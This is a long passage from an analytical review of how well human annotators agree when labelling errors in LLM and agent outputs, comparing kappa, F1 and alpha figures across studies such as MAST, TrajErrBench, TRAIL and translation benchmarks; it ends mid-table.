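Labels for one German riddle show how similar errors can be classified differently. The riddle asks for the name of "the German 9/11", and the answer is *Schicksalstag* ("day of fate"), a name for 9 November. One model answered "11 September 2001", which an annotator labelled "right category, wrong entity". Another answered "the attack of 11 September 2001 (also known as 9/11)", which was labelled "other". A third answered with the Reichstag fire of 1933, which was labelled "hallucinated", a category that in this scheme includes irrelevant answers as well as invented ones. The fire is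 a real event, however, and could reasonably count as the wrong entity in the right category.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low agreement on response types mostly to guidelines that left room for interpretation, including on when to give partial credit and whether a valid alternative needed its own label. They use the types only to describe the results. LLM judges also agreed with people less on response types (kappas of 0.38 to 0.52) than on correctness (about 0.8).

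Raters can disagree about whether an answer is correct even when they have a reference answer. Individual LLM judges rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the reference, but only about 5% of answers that people had simply marked correct. People also disagreed about correctness on 27% of the answers where the two LLM judges disagreed, but on only about 3% where the judges agreed. Detection was easiest when raters could match the answer directly to the reference.

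### When detection is the harder question

In these studies, detection is harder when raters have to work out the correct wording themselves. NUCLE's instructors had no correct version of an essay to compare it with. They had to decide whether each phrase was acceptable, and English often allows several ways to express the same idea.

Detection seems to get easier as the writer's meaning becomes clearer. Di Nuovo and colleagues found that annotators detected errors more consistently in texts based on a comic strip than in texts written under looser conditions. They also cite two studies of learner German. Boyd got a kappa of 0.68 for finding errors in answers to reading questions, and Köhn and Köhn got 0.79 for descriptions of pictures. Both kappas are well above the 0.39 for NUCLE's free essays, although the languages, annotators and error rates also differed.

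An experiment by Lee and colleagues, which Dahlmeier and colleagues describe, gives more direct evidence. Annotators judged the use of articles and noun number, seeing either a single sentence or that sentence and the five before it. The extra context raised kappa from 0.55 to 0.60, a small effect in the expected direction.

Classification is harder when a reference answer easily shows that an output is wrong but gives little information about the cause. A rater can judge a maths answer just by comparing 11% with 89%. To say whether the model noticed a detail and later dropped it, the rater has to follow the reasoning and decide what counts as noticing. Error types also overlap more when they describe causes. A correction usually shows that an error was a spelling mistake, but a single wrong answer can result from both a dropped detail and a later slip.

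Detection is therefore likely to be harder than classification when raters look for false statements in a long LLM-written biography without a list of facts to check against. Classification is likely to be harder when raters explain why a model failed a maths problem or why its code failed its tests. A biography with a complete set of reference facts should be closer to the maths case, even though the text is open-ended.

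None of these studies tested that prediction directly. A direct test could give two groups of raters the same outputs and error types but show only one group a reference answer. If the explanation is right, the reference should raise agreement on whether an output is wrong much more than agreement on the type of error. It could even lower overall agreement on types, because raters would have to classify subtle errors they would otherwise have missed.

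## Studies in which every output is known to have failed

When every output is known to have failed, raters don't have to decide whether there was an error, but they can still disagree about what went wrong. That judgment may involve one easy choice or many hard ones. Kappa was 0.957 when raters sorted LLM judges' mistakes into seven causes, but only 0.472 when Zhou and colleagues' annotators checked failed runs for 17 faults.

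### Fourteen yes-or-no questions about each run

Cemri and colleagues' kappa of 0.88 comes from multi-label annotation, not from a forced choice between failure types. Their list, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), has 14 failure modes, such as repeating a step, withholding information from another agent or stopping too early. The labels they released contain a separate yes or no from each annotator for every mode, so an annotator could mark several modes on one run, or none.

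Later users of the list have kept this format. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied the official MAST instructions, with a newer LLM as the judge, to conversations between small models. Before special training, 88.2% of conversations had a failure in the specification group, 67.8% in the coordination group and 58.8% in the verification group. These add up to 215%, so conversations had failures in just over two of the three groups on average.

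It is less clear whether every run in Cemri and colleagues' agreement study had failed. They define a failure as a system not achieving its intended task, but the released table of human labels has no column for whether a run succeeded. The format also allows an annotator to answer "no" all 14 times. Even if every run had failed, the annotators still had to notice each fault, much as Zhou and colleagues' annotators did with their 17 codes.

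The similar format makes it harder to explain the gap between the two studies only by how kappa is calculated. If Cemri and colleagues' annotators each marked modes about as often as the others did, chance disagreement on a yes-or-no question was at most 50%. A kappa of 0.88 then means they disagreed on at most 6% of decisions, compared with 13% in Zhou and colleagues' study. Cemri and colleagues' annotators therefore agreed more often, perhaps because their runs were easier to judge or because they had spent longer working out what each mode meant.

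The 0.88 must also combine several comparisons, because Cohen's kappa compares only two raters and there were three. The natural solution is to average the three pairs, but kappa could still be calculated either for each mode separately or for all modes pooled. With five runs in a round, a separate kappa for a mode would be based on five answers from each annotator, and would be undefined if neither annotator in a pair marked the mode. Pooling avoids this, but it counts agreement that comes from knowing which modes are common as better than chance.

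### Revising the list until raters agree

In Cemri and colleagues' study, three annotators labelled 15 traces, or records of runs, in three rounds of five. They labelled each round independently, then discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions before starting on new traces. The released labels, however, cover 19 traces in four rounds. The list of failure modes had 18 entries in the first of those rounds, 17 in the next two and 14 in the last.

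Some of the gain from a process like this is real. An agent that keeps repeating a step could be marked for "step repetition", for being "unaware of termination conditions", or for both. If the annotators find that they have been labelling such runs differently, they can write a rule that helps anyone who later uses the list. Deleting a mode that nobody can apply consistently may also improve the list.

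Agreement can also rise for less useful reasons. Raters who discuss their disagreements learn one another's habits, some of which are never written into the definitions. Merging failure modes can raise agreement too, as can stopping after a round in which it was high by chance.

Luck matters in rounds this small. Suppose two raters have a true kappa of 0.75 and answer "yes" to a fifth of the questions. Five traces and 14 modes give them 70 decisions, and about 18% of the time they will disagree on three or fewer, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.87 or higher. Over three rounds, they have about a 45% chance of reaching that figure at least once without getting any better. (This treats the decisions as unrelated. Averaging over three pairs of raters would reduce the effect.)

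Cemri and colleagues consider the revisions legitimate because the agreement study was part of building the taxonomy. They wanted failure modes with clear boundaries that would apply to other systems, and disagreement between annotators is a good way to find unclear boundaries. Their defence seems fair, because anyone using the final list needs to know how well people agree on the final definitions, which the first draft's kappa doesn't measure. The annotators also labelled new traces in each round, so they weren't repeating answers they had already agreed on.

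However, the 0.88 is closer to the agreement that three people can reach after developing a list together than to the agreement a newcomer could expect from reading it. On systems they hadn't used to develop the list, kappa was still high at 0.79, but disagreement rose from 12% to 21% of the level expected by chance. Having different people apply the list would be a harder test. Luan and colleagues' annotators, who used four of its categories on failed web tasks, had kappas between 0.37 and 0.72.

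Most of the labels that people use also come from outside the human agreement study. An LLM judge labelled the 1,642 traces in the main MAST dataset, and human agreement of 0.88 doesn't show how reliable that judge was.

### Choosing the step that mattered

Other studies ask raters to find one decisive mistake. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduced TrajErrBench, a set of 486 failed agent runs. Of these, 400 were airline or retail customer service tasks that averaged 29 steps, and 86 were coding tasks that averaged 120. Three annotators from a pool of 20 labelled each run, looking for the earliest step at which a correct action, followed by a correct continuation, would have turned the failure into a success.

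In one airline run, a customer wanted to change a booking and had $200 to spend on extras. The agent left a $30 insurance fee out of its sums at step 13. At step 25, it offered to upgrade only the outbound flight to business class, although the airline required the same class for every flight in a booking. From step 33, it kept retrying payments that couldn't work. The annotators chose step 25 because the missing fee hadn't made failure inevitable, and the payment errors happened only because the agent was pursuing an impossible upgrade.

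Two raters could easily notice all of these mistakes and still choose different ones. Even so, agreement on the step was very high for customer service and fairly high for coding. Agreement was much lower when the raters described the mistake.

| What the annotators decided | Customer service: Fleiss' kappa | Raw agreement | Coding: Fleiss' kappa | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive step | 0.91 | 91.2% | 0.67 | 66.7% |
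| Stage of the agent's work (five options) | 0.73 | 84.0% | 0.42 | 61.8% |
| What the mistake contradicted (three options) | 0.41 | 68.9% | 0.38 | 52.4% |

Kappa for the step is almost the same as raw agreement, as expected with dozens of steps to choose from.

The 0.67 for coding excludes the hardest runs. Annotators labelled 110 coding runs, but Qi and colleagues kept only the 86 in which at least two of the three annotators chose the same step, and discarded the 24 in which no two agreed. Given that rule, raw agreement of 66.7% means that all three annotators agreed on half of the 86 runs and only two agreed on the other half. Including the discarded runs lowers raw agreement to 52% and kappa to just over 0.5.

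Discarding these runs makes sense if the aim is a set of trustworthy answers for testing software, but it also sets a minimum for measured agreement. In every remaining run, at least one of the three pairs of annotators agrees, so annotators who picked steps at random would get a kappa of about 0.33 on those runs.

### Suggestions from three models

Qi and colleagues' annotators had the details of how each run failed, such as which tests the code hadn't passed, along with suggested answers from three LLMs. To check whether the suggestions had influenced the annotators, Qi and colleagues compared each model's suggestion with the final human label. They also had the same models look for the decisive step without the details of the failure.

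| Model | Customer service: without details | With details | Coding: without details | With details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 64.5% | 17.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.5% | 76.8% | 17.4% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.5% | 53.2% | 10.5% | 55.8% |

All three models matched the human labels much more often when they had the details. The details may have made the decisive step easier to find, which would fit the idea that a reference answer makes errors easier to notice. But the annotators also saw the answers the models gave with the details, and not necessarily the answers they gave without them, so some of the improvement could come from annotators following the models' suggestions.

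Qi and colleagues point out that no single model consistently determined the final labels, so annotators were not simply copying one model. But the models' suggestions could still have narrowed the annotators' choices. Suppose the three models propose three different steps and annotators always pick one of them. Two annotators choosing at random would then agree a third of the time, even in a run with 120 steps. With chance agreement at one third, kappa would fall from 0.67 to 0.50 for the coding runs, but only from 0.91 to 0.87 for customer service.

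A group of annotators who never saw the suggestions would show how much the suggestions affected agreement. Without such a group, the customer-service figure seems fairly reliable, but the coding figure could be considerably too high.

### Same step, different description

The third question in Qi and colleagues' study had the fewest options and the lowest agreement. Annotators had to say whether a mistake contradicted the task instructions, something earlier in the run, or another part of the same step. These categories can overlap. If a customer sets a limit of $200 and an agent finds that a flight costs $300 but books it anyway, the agent has ignored both an instruction and an earlier search result.

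Annotators who choose different steps are describing different mistakes, so some disagreement about the category must come from disagreement about the step. But that can't explain most of it in the customer-service runs, where pairs of annotators chose different steps 8.8% of the time and different categories 31.1% of the time. Even if every pair that chose different steps also chose different categories, pairs that chose the same step must have chosen different categories nearly a quarter of the time.

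Correcting for chance explains part of the gap between 0.91 for the step and 0.41 for the category. Two annotators would agree on the category by chance about 47% of the time, and almost never on the step. But raw agreement was also 22 percentage points lower for the category, so annotators did find the category harder to agree on.

The category kappa for coding is probably even lower than Qi and colleagues report. With three options, chance agreement in Fleiss' version is at least a third, so with raw agreement of 52.4%, kappa can be at most 0.29. Counting "environment anomaly", which they use elsewhere as a fourth category, raises the limit to 0.37, below the published 0.38. Kappa could reach these limits only if the annotators used the categories equally often. In the final labels, 73% of the coding mistakes were labelled as contradicting the task instructions, which suggests that the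 true figure is well below the limit.

Agreement ranged from almost perfect to barely moderate, even though the runs and annotators were the same and every run had failed. Finding the mistake was easier than describing it, at least for people who had been told how the run failed.

### Agreement before and after discussion

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, also asked people to trace failures to their source. Their dataset, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Three annotators, each with at least a year of experience building such systems, named the component responsible for each failure and the step at which that failure became inevitable.

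Before the annotators discussed their answers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. They then reviewed every run that at least one of them had marked as uncertain and talked until they agreed. In a third round, each annotator checked some of the others' labels. Chen and colleagues report that the final labels were unanimous.

A kappa calculated from those final labels would be 1 even if the first-round alpha had been 0.2. Unanimity after discussion doesn't show whether another team would reach the same decision, since one confident annotator may have persuaded the other two. The first-round figures are the ones to compare with other studies, and Chen and colleagues were right to publish them.

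In the first round, the three annotators divided the runs evenly among themselves, but at least some runs must have had two or more independent labels, or there would have been no pairs to compare. Chen and colleagues don't report how many did, which makes it hard to judge how precise the 0.64 is.

Agreement is expected to be higher on the component than on the step. Only one component acts at each step, so annotators who agree on the step also agree on the component. They can also agree on the component while choosing different steps.

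Who&When, an older set that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, contains 184 failures labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. Its annotators also settled uncertain labels by discussion. The records show what each agent wrote but not the information it had received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the cases, a developer couldn't reliably trace the failure from these records. Annotators can still agree on such a case, but their agreement may come more from the discussion than from the evidence.

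Raters from the two projects could disagree even if they made no mistakes, because the projects define the decisive step differently. Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 10 and a fact-checking agent misses it at step 12. Under Qi and colleagues' rule, which follows Who&When, the decisive step is step 10, since a correct action there would have prevented the failure. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, it is step 12, because the run was still recoverable until the checker missed the error.

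### Errors that researchers insert

When researchers insert an error, they know what reviewers should find, which they don't know for a naturally occurring failure. If they change one equation in a paper and two reviewers miss it, they can count two misses. The share of inserted errors that each reviewer finds is a direct measure of sensitivity, which kappa can't provide on a sample that contains only failures.

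Inserting an error does not fully guarantee that the output has failed, because a changed equation might still be correct or might not affect the paper's conclusions. The original paper may also contain mistakes, so a reviewer who reports an error that the researcher didn't insert may still be right. Someone usually has to judge whether the error a reviewer describes is the one the researcher inserted, and people can disagree about that too.

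In FLAWS, a benchmark built by inserting errors into scientific papers, annotators disagreed on 32 of 285 judgments. Their 89% agreement is close to the 91% that Qi and colleagues' annotators reached for the decisive step in customer service. If the FLAWS annotators were answering a yes-or-no question, that agreement would give a kappa of 0.78 if each said "yes" half the time, but 0.38 if each said "yes" 90% of the time.

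### A failed run still contains correct steps

Even when a run is known to have failed, annotators must decide which of its steps contain errors. In a pilot study, Qi and colleagues asked three annotators to judge every step of 50 failed runs, 1,373 steps in all. The annotators could mark a step as containing an error only if they pointed to specific evidence, such as a broken instruction. Fleiss' kappa for whether a step contained an error was 0.538.

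All three annotators marked 381 steps as wrong. Together with the kappa, this implies that they disagreed on roughly a third of the steps, or about 460. Qi and colleagues counted every disagreement as "no error", so 381 is a cautious count. Although every run had failed, only some of its steps were wrong, so the annotators still had to decide whether each step contained an error.

Deciding what became of the errors was harder still. The same annotators sorted the 331 errors that hadn't decided the outcome into those the agent later repaired, those that persisted and those that never affected anything, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.378. Qi and colleagues say that they kept a label only when all three annotators independently agreed, yet the published counts (205, 104 and 22) include all 331 errors. A kappa of 0.378 means that the independent labels sometimes differed, so the annotators presumably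 settled those cases in a further step.

The table compares these results with earlier failure-only studies. It leaves out the study by Cemri and colleagues because it isn't certain that all of the runs in that study had failed.

| Study | What raters decided | Outputs | Raters per output | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* | One of seven causes | 30 | 2 | 0.957 (Cohen) |
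| Qi and colleagues, customer service | The decisive step | 400 | 3 | 0.91 (Fleiss) |
| *NovelAPIBench* | One of six categories | 61 | 2 | 0.88 (Cohen) |
| Qi and colleagues, coding | The decisive step | 86 | 3 | 0.67 (Fleiss) |
| Chen and colleagues | The decisive step | Up to 220 | Not stated | 0.64 (Krippendorff) |
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes or no for each of 17 codes | 42 | 2 | 0.472 (pooled) |
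| Qi and colleagues, customer service | One of three kinds of contradiction | 400 | 3 | 0.41 (Fleiss) |

Raters had to pick exactly one answer in studies at both ends of the table, so forcing a choice doesn't ensure agreement either. A short list of options doesn't ensure it, since the lowest agreement was on a choice among three. Raters agreed most when the evidence pointed clearly to one answer. Knowing that an output failed can help them look for that evidence, but it can't clarify the boundary between two descriptions of the same mistake.

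## Studies in which an output may be correct

Zhou and colleagues set out to study only failed runs, but their annotators could answer "no" for each of the 17 codes. The annotators labelled a main sample of 60 runs, drawn from 4,566 recorded as failures. Zhou and colleagues then checked these 60 and dropped 18, including six (a tenth of the sample) whose answers were correct or equivalent to a correct one. Other failure-only samples that rely on automatic scoring may well include correct answers too.

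The two annotators agreed on 86.8% of their 714 decisions. Zhou and colleagues also compared each annotator with an LLM, and readers can use those figures to calculate how the decisions divided, to within one or two decisions.

| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 57 | 34 |
| First annotator: no | 60 | 563 |

Most of the agreement is on decisions where neither annotator reported an error. At least one annotator reported an error in 151 decisions, and both did in only 57 of those (38%). Someone who answered "no" every time would have agreed with the first annotator on 87.3% of decisions, slightly more often than the second annotator did.

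The 95% confidence interval for the annotators' kappa of 0.472 runs from 0.39 to 0.55. Zhou and colleagues also report F1, which leaves out the shared "no" answers. With one rater's marks as predictions and the other's as the reference, precision is the share of predictions that match the reference, recall is the share of the reference that the predictions cover, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. For two raters answering yes-or-no questions, it simplifies to:

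F1 = 2 × decisions where both say yes / (first rater's yes answers + second rater's yes answers)

Here F1 is 114 / (91 + 117), or 0.55, whichever annotator serves as the reference. F1 doesn't correct for chance, but two annotators who said "yes" at random at these rates would get only about 0.14. These two agreed far more than that, though each reported many errors that the other didn't.

The LLM's average F1 with the two annotators was 0.61, higher than the annotators' F1 of 0.55 with each other. But that average combines 0.74 with the second annotator and about 0.47 with the first. The LLM's judgments of what counts as an error were much closer to the second annotator's, and the data can't show which annotator was right.

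### Why studies of marked text use F1

Raters who underline errors in a text don't judge a fixed list of items. A 20-word sentence contains 210 possible stretches of consecutive words, and a rater who underlines one hasn't considered and rejected the other 209. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) points out that Cohen's kappa needs a fixed set of units, whereas raters can differ in the number and position of the stretches (or "spans") they mark. Without a count of the stretches that both raters accepted, researchers can't calculate observed or chance agreement, but they can still calculate F1, which uses only the marked spans.

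Researchers can get a fixed set of units by counting each word as a separate decision, as Dahlmeier and colleagues did for learner essays. But then a rater who underlines a ten-word phrase is counted as making ten "yes" decisions about one error, and kappa would change if the units were characters or sentences.

When errors are rare, raters share many "no" answers, and kappa approaches F1 as that number grows. If Zhou and colleagues' annotators had agreed on ten times as many "no" answers, with everything else the same, kappa would have risen from 0.47 to 0.54. In a long text with a few short errors, kappa and F1 would therefore be similar for any reasonable way of counting the correct stretches.

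The main drawback of F1 is that an output both raters leave unmarked adds nothing to the calculation, even though they agree completely that it is correct. Kasner and colleagues use a separate score for outputs that at least one rater left blank. The score is 1 if both left the output blank, 1/2 if the other rater made one mark and 1/4 if the other made three.

F1 also depends on what counts as a match. Some studies count any overlap, even a single character, as a match, while others give partial credit for partial overlap. Many report one figure for matches in location and a lower one for matches in both location and error type.

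### Errors in translations

In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) compared human annotators on three sets of translations. Two came from WMT, an annual machine translation conference, and the third consisted of web pages. English source passages were typically around 140 words long. In the WMT23 and web sets, annotators chose from more than 20 types of error and marked each error as major or minor. In the WMT25 set, they marked only the location and severity of each error. In all three sets, they could leave a passage unmarked.

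| F1 between human annotators | WMT23 | Web pages | WMT25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language pairs | 2 | 70 | 14 |
| Marks that overlap at all | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Marked characters | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Passages with no error | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

Even at the highest figure, 0.51, about half of the marks had no counterpart from the other annotator, although the matching rule was lenient and required only one shared character.

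The last row, agreement on which passages were free of errors, comes closest to measuring error detection. Annotators hardly agreed on this in the two sets with detailed error types. Almaghout and colleagues suggest that annotators often disagree about whether a slight imperfection in a long, nearly perfect translation counts as a minor error.

The length of the passages makes this worse. Suppose a good translation has eight sentences, and two annotators each independently object to one sentence in ten. Each annotator would leave the passage unmarked 43% of the time, but both would do so only 19% of the time. They would agree on 82% of the individual sentences. The share of passages that were free of errors also affects these F1 scores, but Almaghout and colleagues don't report it.

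In the WMT23 set, agreement was generally worst for rare types of error. F1 was 0.37 for mistranslation, the most common type, but 0.04 for currency formats and 0.01 for inconsistent use of terms. On the web pages, however, F1 was 0.25 for date formats and 0.23 for currency formats, both rare, but only 0.13 for awkward style and 0.10 for grammar, which were much more common. A date in the wrong format is easier to recognise than awkward style, which is a matter of taste. Rarity probably matters, partly because annotators get little practice and the figures rest on few examples, but how clearly the type is defined seems to matter too.

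Missed errors may explain much of the low agreement. Almaghout and colleagues describe an experiment by Zouhar and colleagues in which annotators marked 0.5 errors per passage on their own and 1.6 when an AI system suggested errors to them. The annotators were also more consistent with each other when they had the suggestions. They may have accepted suggestions that pointed to real errors they would have missed, or they may have followed the same suggestions whether or not they were right.

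Agreement was very high when one obvious error determined the score. About 60% of the translations from English into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and annotators were instructed to score these zero. Krippendorff's alpha for the human annotators' scores was above 0.90 for every kind of text. For nearly all of the other language pairs, it was below 0.667, a common threshold for drawing even tentative conclusions. The LLMs gave the Modern Standard Arabic translations high scores, so their agreement with people was worse than chance.

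### Errors in hotel summaries

In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked crowd workers to check "hotel highlights", short summaries that an LLM had written from hotel descriptions. The workers underlined anything that was missing from the description, taken out of context or contradicted by it. Two workers checked each of 496 highlights, and their marks suggested that 58% of the highlights had no errors.

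| Descriptions | F1 for place | F1 for place and type |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Shorter | 0.28 | 0.11 |

Marks that matched in place also matched in type a little under 40% of the time with the shorter descriptions and nearly 60% of the time with the longer ones. The rate for the shorter descriptions is about what chance alone would produce, judging from how common the three types were overall. These comparisons are rough, but they suggest that the workers had trouble both locating errors and classifying them.

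A more serious problem is that only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, one of which was a highlight for a hotel in Dubai that described views across the Hudson River to New Jersey. The results evidently include the workers who failed, since getting two sets of marks for 496 highlights required all 124 workers to mark eight each. Experts at the company reviewed 60 of the marks and found that 32 were on text with no actual error.

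Agreement can also rise when raters mark the same correct information as an error. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers underlined correct information because they couldn't quickly find it in the description. This problem was worse with the longer descriptions, where F1 was higher. If a description mentions a rooftop pool in its last line, two hurried workers might both miss that line and conclude that the LLM invented the pool.

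Kasner and colleagues used a qualifying test to choose crowd workers, who then marked errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that LLMs had written from data. The researchers later reviewed 108 of the marks and judged only 49 correct. In another 17, the worker had found a real problem but given it the wrong type, and 31 were simply wrong.

The researchers also looked at marks made by LLMs. The marks they judged correct had only 51% overlap with the human marks, or 24% if the error type also had to match. A low F1 between two raters can therefore mean that each found real errors the other missed, or that one or both marked things that weren't errors.

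### Mixed samples with near-perfect agreement

Two older datasets show that raters can agree very well even when some outputs are correct. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of step-by-step solutions generated by Google's PaLM 2. For four kinds of task, at least three people checked each solution and marked the first step that contained a mistake, if there was one.

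| Task | Solutions with a mistake, out of 300 | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words alphabetically | 266 | 0.979 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 260 | 0.998 |
| Logical deduction | 294 | 0.996 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 238 | 0.984 |

The sample for each task had 255 solutions with wrong answers and 45 with right ones, so 85% of the answers were wrong by design. Annotators still had to check the steps themselves, because they couldn't reliably tell from the final answer whether the steps contained a mistake. At least 39 of the 45 right answers in logical deduction followed a mistake, and at least 17 of the wrong answers in arithmetic had no mistake in any labelled step.

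Mistakes in these tasks were fairly easy to identify. In one solution, the model was sorting four words and left out "hypochlorite" in the fourth step, which anyone could see by comparing the two lists. Tyen and colleagues chose the tasks partly because mistakes were likely to be unambiguous and to require no expertise to spot. Annotators also stopped at the first mistake, so they didn't have to decide whether a valid deduction from a false step was itself an error.

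Still, the alphas reflect agreement on where the first mistake is more than agreement on whether there is one. Only six of the 300 logical deduction solutions had no mistake, so agreement on that task was almost entirely about which step contained the first mistake. Annotators didn't classify the mistakes.

*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) is a better test of detection. Its dataset, ReaLMistake, contains 900 responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B on three tasks: writing maths problems that meet certain requirements, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether questions can be answered. About 62% of GPT-4's responses and 80% of Llama 2's contained an error. One expert labelled each response and another verified the label, which took about six minutes per response in total.

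To check the labels, experts judged 35 responses from each combination of model and task. Their average F1 against the labels was 95.7%. This is hard to compare with the 55% between Zhou and colleagues' annotators, because a high F1 is easier to get when errors are common. Someone who called all of Llama 2's responses wrong would get an F1 of about 89%.

GPT-4's maths problems were the hardest set for the experts. The published precision and recall fit a sample with 22 errors, of which the experts found 18, with no false alarms. That gives an F1 of 90% but a kappa of only 0.77. This is still good agreement for detection on a mixed sample, but it is agreement with labels that two people had already settled. Two experts working independently could disagree more.

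Kamoi and colleagues removed responses if it was debatable whether they contained an error, or if they had other kinds of error, such as bad grammar. This removed only 3.8% of cases, so the choice of tasks probably contributed more to the high agreement. Kamoi and colleagues avoided tasks like ordinary summarisation, in which raters have to judge whether a summary includes the important points, and wrote instructions that made each requirement checkable. In most real uses of LLMs, the requirements are harder to check.

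### When almost every run has an error

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) let annotators report that a run had no errors, but they seldom did. The dataset contains records of 148 agent runs on research and coding tasks, logged as 1,987 steps, each a single action such as a call to a model or a tool. Annotators found errors in 144 runs (97%) but in only 575 steps (29%). As with the learner essays, agreement on whether an error is present would therefore mean little for whole runs but more for single steps.

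The high rate partly reflects what counted as an error. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 42% of the total. Annotators gave one run the top overall score of 5 despite an error in one step, where the agent had left out a formatting tag.

Deshpande and colleagues describe agreement as high because reviewers changed the labels on only 5.6% of the steps they checked in coding runs and 5.3% in research runs. But these reviewers were checking existing labels, and people may accept a label that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. Most steps had no error to label. Reviewers changed 25 of the 444 coding steps they checked. If errors were as common in those steps as in the full set, about 84 of them contained errors, and the changes could affect as many as 30% of those.

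A later critique gives more reason for doubt. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, describe three problems with the labels:

- **Location:** An agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with invalid arguments. The annotations put the error in the tool's step twice, then in the model's step for later calls with the same fault.
- **Overlapping types:** One step has both "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance" as labels, because the model answered without using its search agent. Both labels describe the same behaviour.
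- **Contradicted explanations:** One annotation accuses an agent of wasting resources by repeating a search with empty parameters. The record shows two searches with different wording, and the second followed the tool's advice to be less specific.

Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software. They used TRAIL to show that their own system performs well, so they have little reason to discredit the labels, and readers can check the examples against the public records. But they don't estimate how common such problems are, and three examples are too few to show that the labels are unreliable overall. The first two problems could lower agreement between careful annotators who saw the same fault.

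### Reading these results next to the failure-only studies

The studies measured agreement in such different ways that even ranking them is difficult.

| Study | What raters could find free of errors | Share with an error | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | One of 17 codes on a failed run | About 15% of answers were "yes" | Kappa 0.472, F1 0.55 |
| Almaghout and colleagues | A translated passage | Not reported | F1 0.36 to 0.51 for place |
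| Schmidtová and colleagues | A hotel highlight | 42% | F1 0.28 to 0.34 for place, 0.11 to 0.20 with type |
| Tyen and colleagues | A step-by-step solution | 79% to 98% | Alpha 0.979 to 0.998 |
| Kamoi and colleagues | A response | 62% to 81% | F1 0.957 against settled labels |
| Deshpande and colleagues | A logged step | 29% | Reviewers changed 5% to 6% of steps |

The choice of statistic alone can produce a gap as large as the one between the F1 of 0.51 for translations and the kappa of 0.88 for sorting failed programs into six categories in *NovelAPIBench*. Zhou and colleagues' annotators agreed 87% of the time, with an F1 of 0.55 and a kappa of 0.47, and all three figures describe the same decisions. Pooling the 17 codes also affects that kappa. The gap between translations and failed programs is therefore not enough to conclude that including outputs that may be correct lowers agreement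 by more than a third.

The raters and tasks differ just as much. Some of Schmidtová and colleagues' crowd workers didn't notice that the Hudson River isn't in Dubai, while Kamoi and colleagues' experts had trained on practice cases. Tyen and colleagues' annotators needed no expertise to check whether a word was missing from a list. Agreement in these studies ranges from very low to almost perfect, even excluding Zhou and colleagues, whose sample was failure-only. The difference between these studies' average agreement and that of the failure-only studies would mostly reflect which tasks researchers chose. Studies that asked the same raters to detect and classify errors are better evidence.

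## How to compare two reliability figures

It makes sense to compare agreement figures from two studies only if the raters faced similar decisions. Before looking at either number, a reader needs to know seven things about each study:

1. What did the raters know in advance, for example that every output was wrong?
2. Which answers could they give, and what counted as a match?
3. What was one decision about: a whole output, a step, a word, or one error type on one output?
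4. How common was each answer?
5. How many categories were there?
6. Does the figure cover one question, or does it pool decisions from several?
7. Had the raters discussed their labels or definitions before the researchers measured agreement?

A different answer to any of these questions can change the figure even when the raters' skill stays the same. Pooling had a large effect in a hospital study. Çetin and Danış (2026), in *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, had three emergency physicians review the records of 117 patients with urinary catheters. For each patient, the physicians ticked any of nine valid reasons for the catheter, or a tenth box for "no valid reason". Pooled over all 1,170 yes-or-no decisions, the kappa between the senior physician and one of the others was 0.63. Their kappa was 0.17 on whether the catheter was justified at all, which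 was the point of the audit. Working alone, the three physicians would have reported unjustified catheters in 0.9%, 8.5% and 25.6% of patients.

Agreement also depends on how fine the categories are and what counts as a match. In *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), LLMs labelled web pages by subject, giving each page one or two labels, and two LLMs counted as agreeing if they shared any label. On the same pages, one model's kappa with two reference models was 0.88 for broad subjects and 0.64 for the finest ones. Requiring identical labels would have lowered raw agreement.

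Cemri and colleagues' experts spent about ten hours resolving disagreements. Çetin and Danış's physicians had no practice session and never discussed the checklist, so their figures are closer to what strangers would get using the checklist alone.

### Recovering the agreement table

When two raters answer a yes-or-no question, there are four possible results: both say "yes", both say "no", only the first says "yes", or only the second does. The shares of these four results add up to 100%, so three independent figures are enough to calculate them all. Those figures can be raw agreement and each rater's share of "yes" answers, or accuracy, precision and recall.

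Readers can sometimes reconstruct a table from figures that look unhelpful. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used three small LLMs to judge answers from medical chatbots, including whether an answer suggested lab tests or a specialist.

| Judges | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and OLMo | 97.58% | 0.000 |
| Llama and Qwen | 96.22% | 0.000 |
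| OLMo and Qwen | 96.24% | 0.375 |

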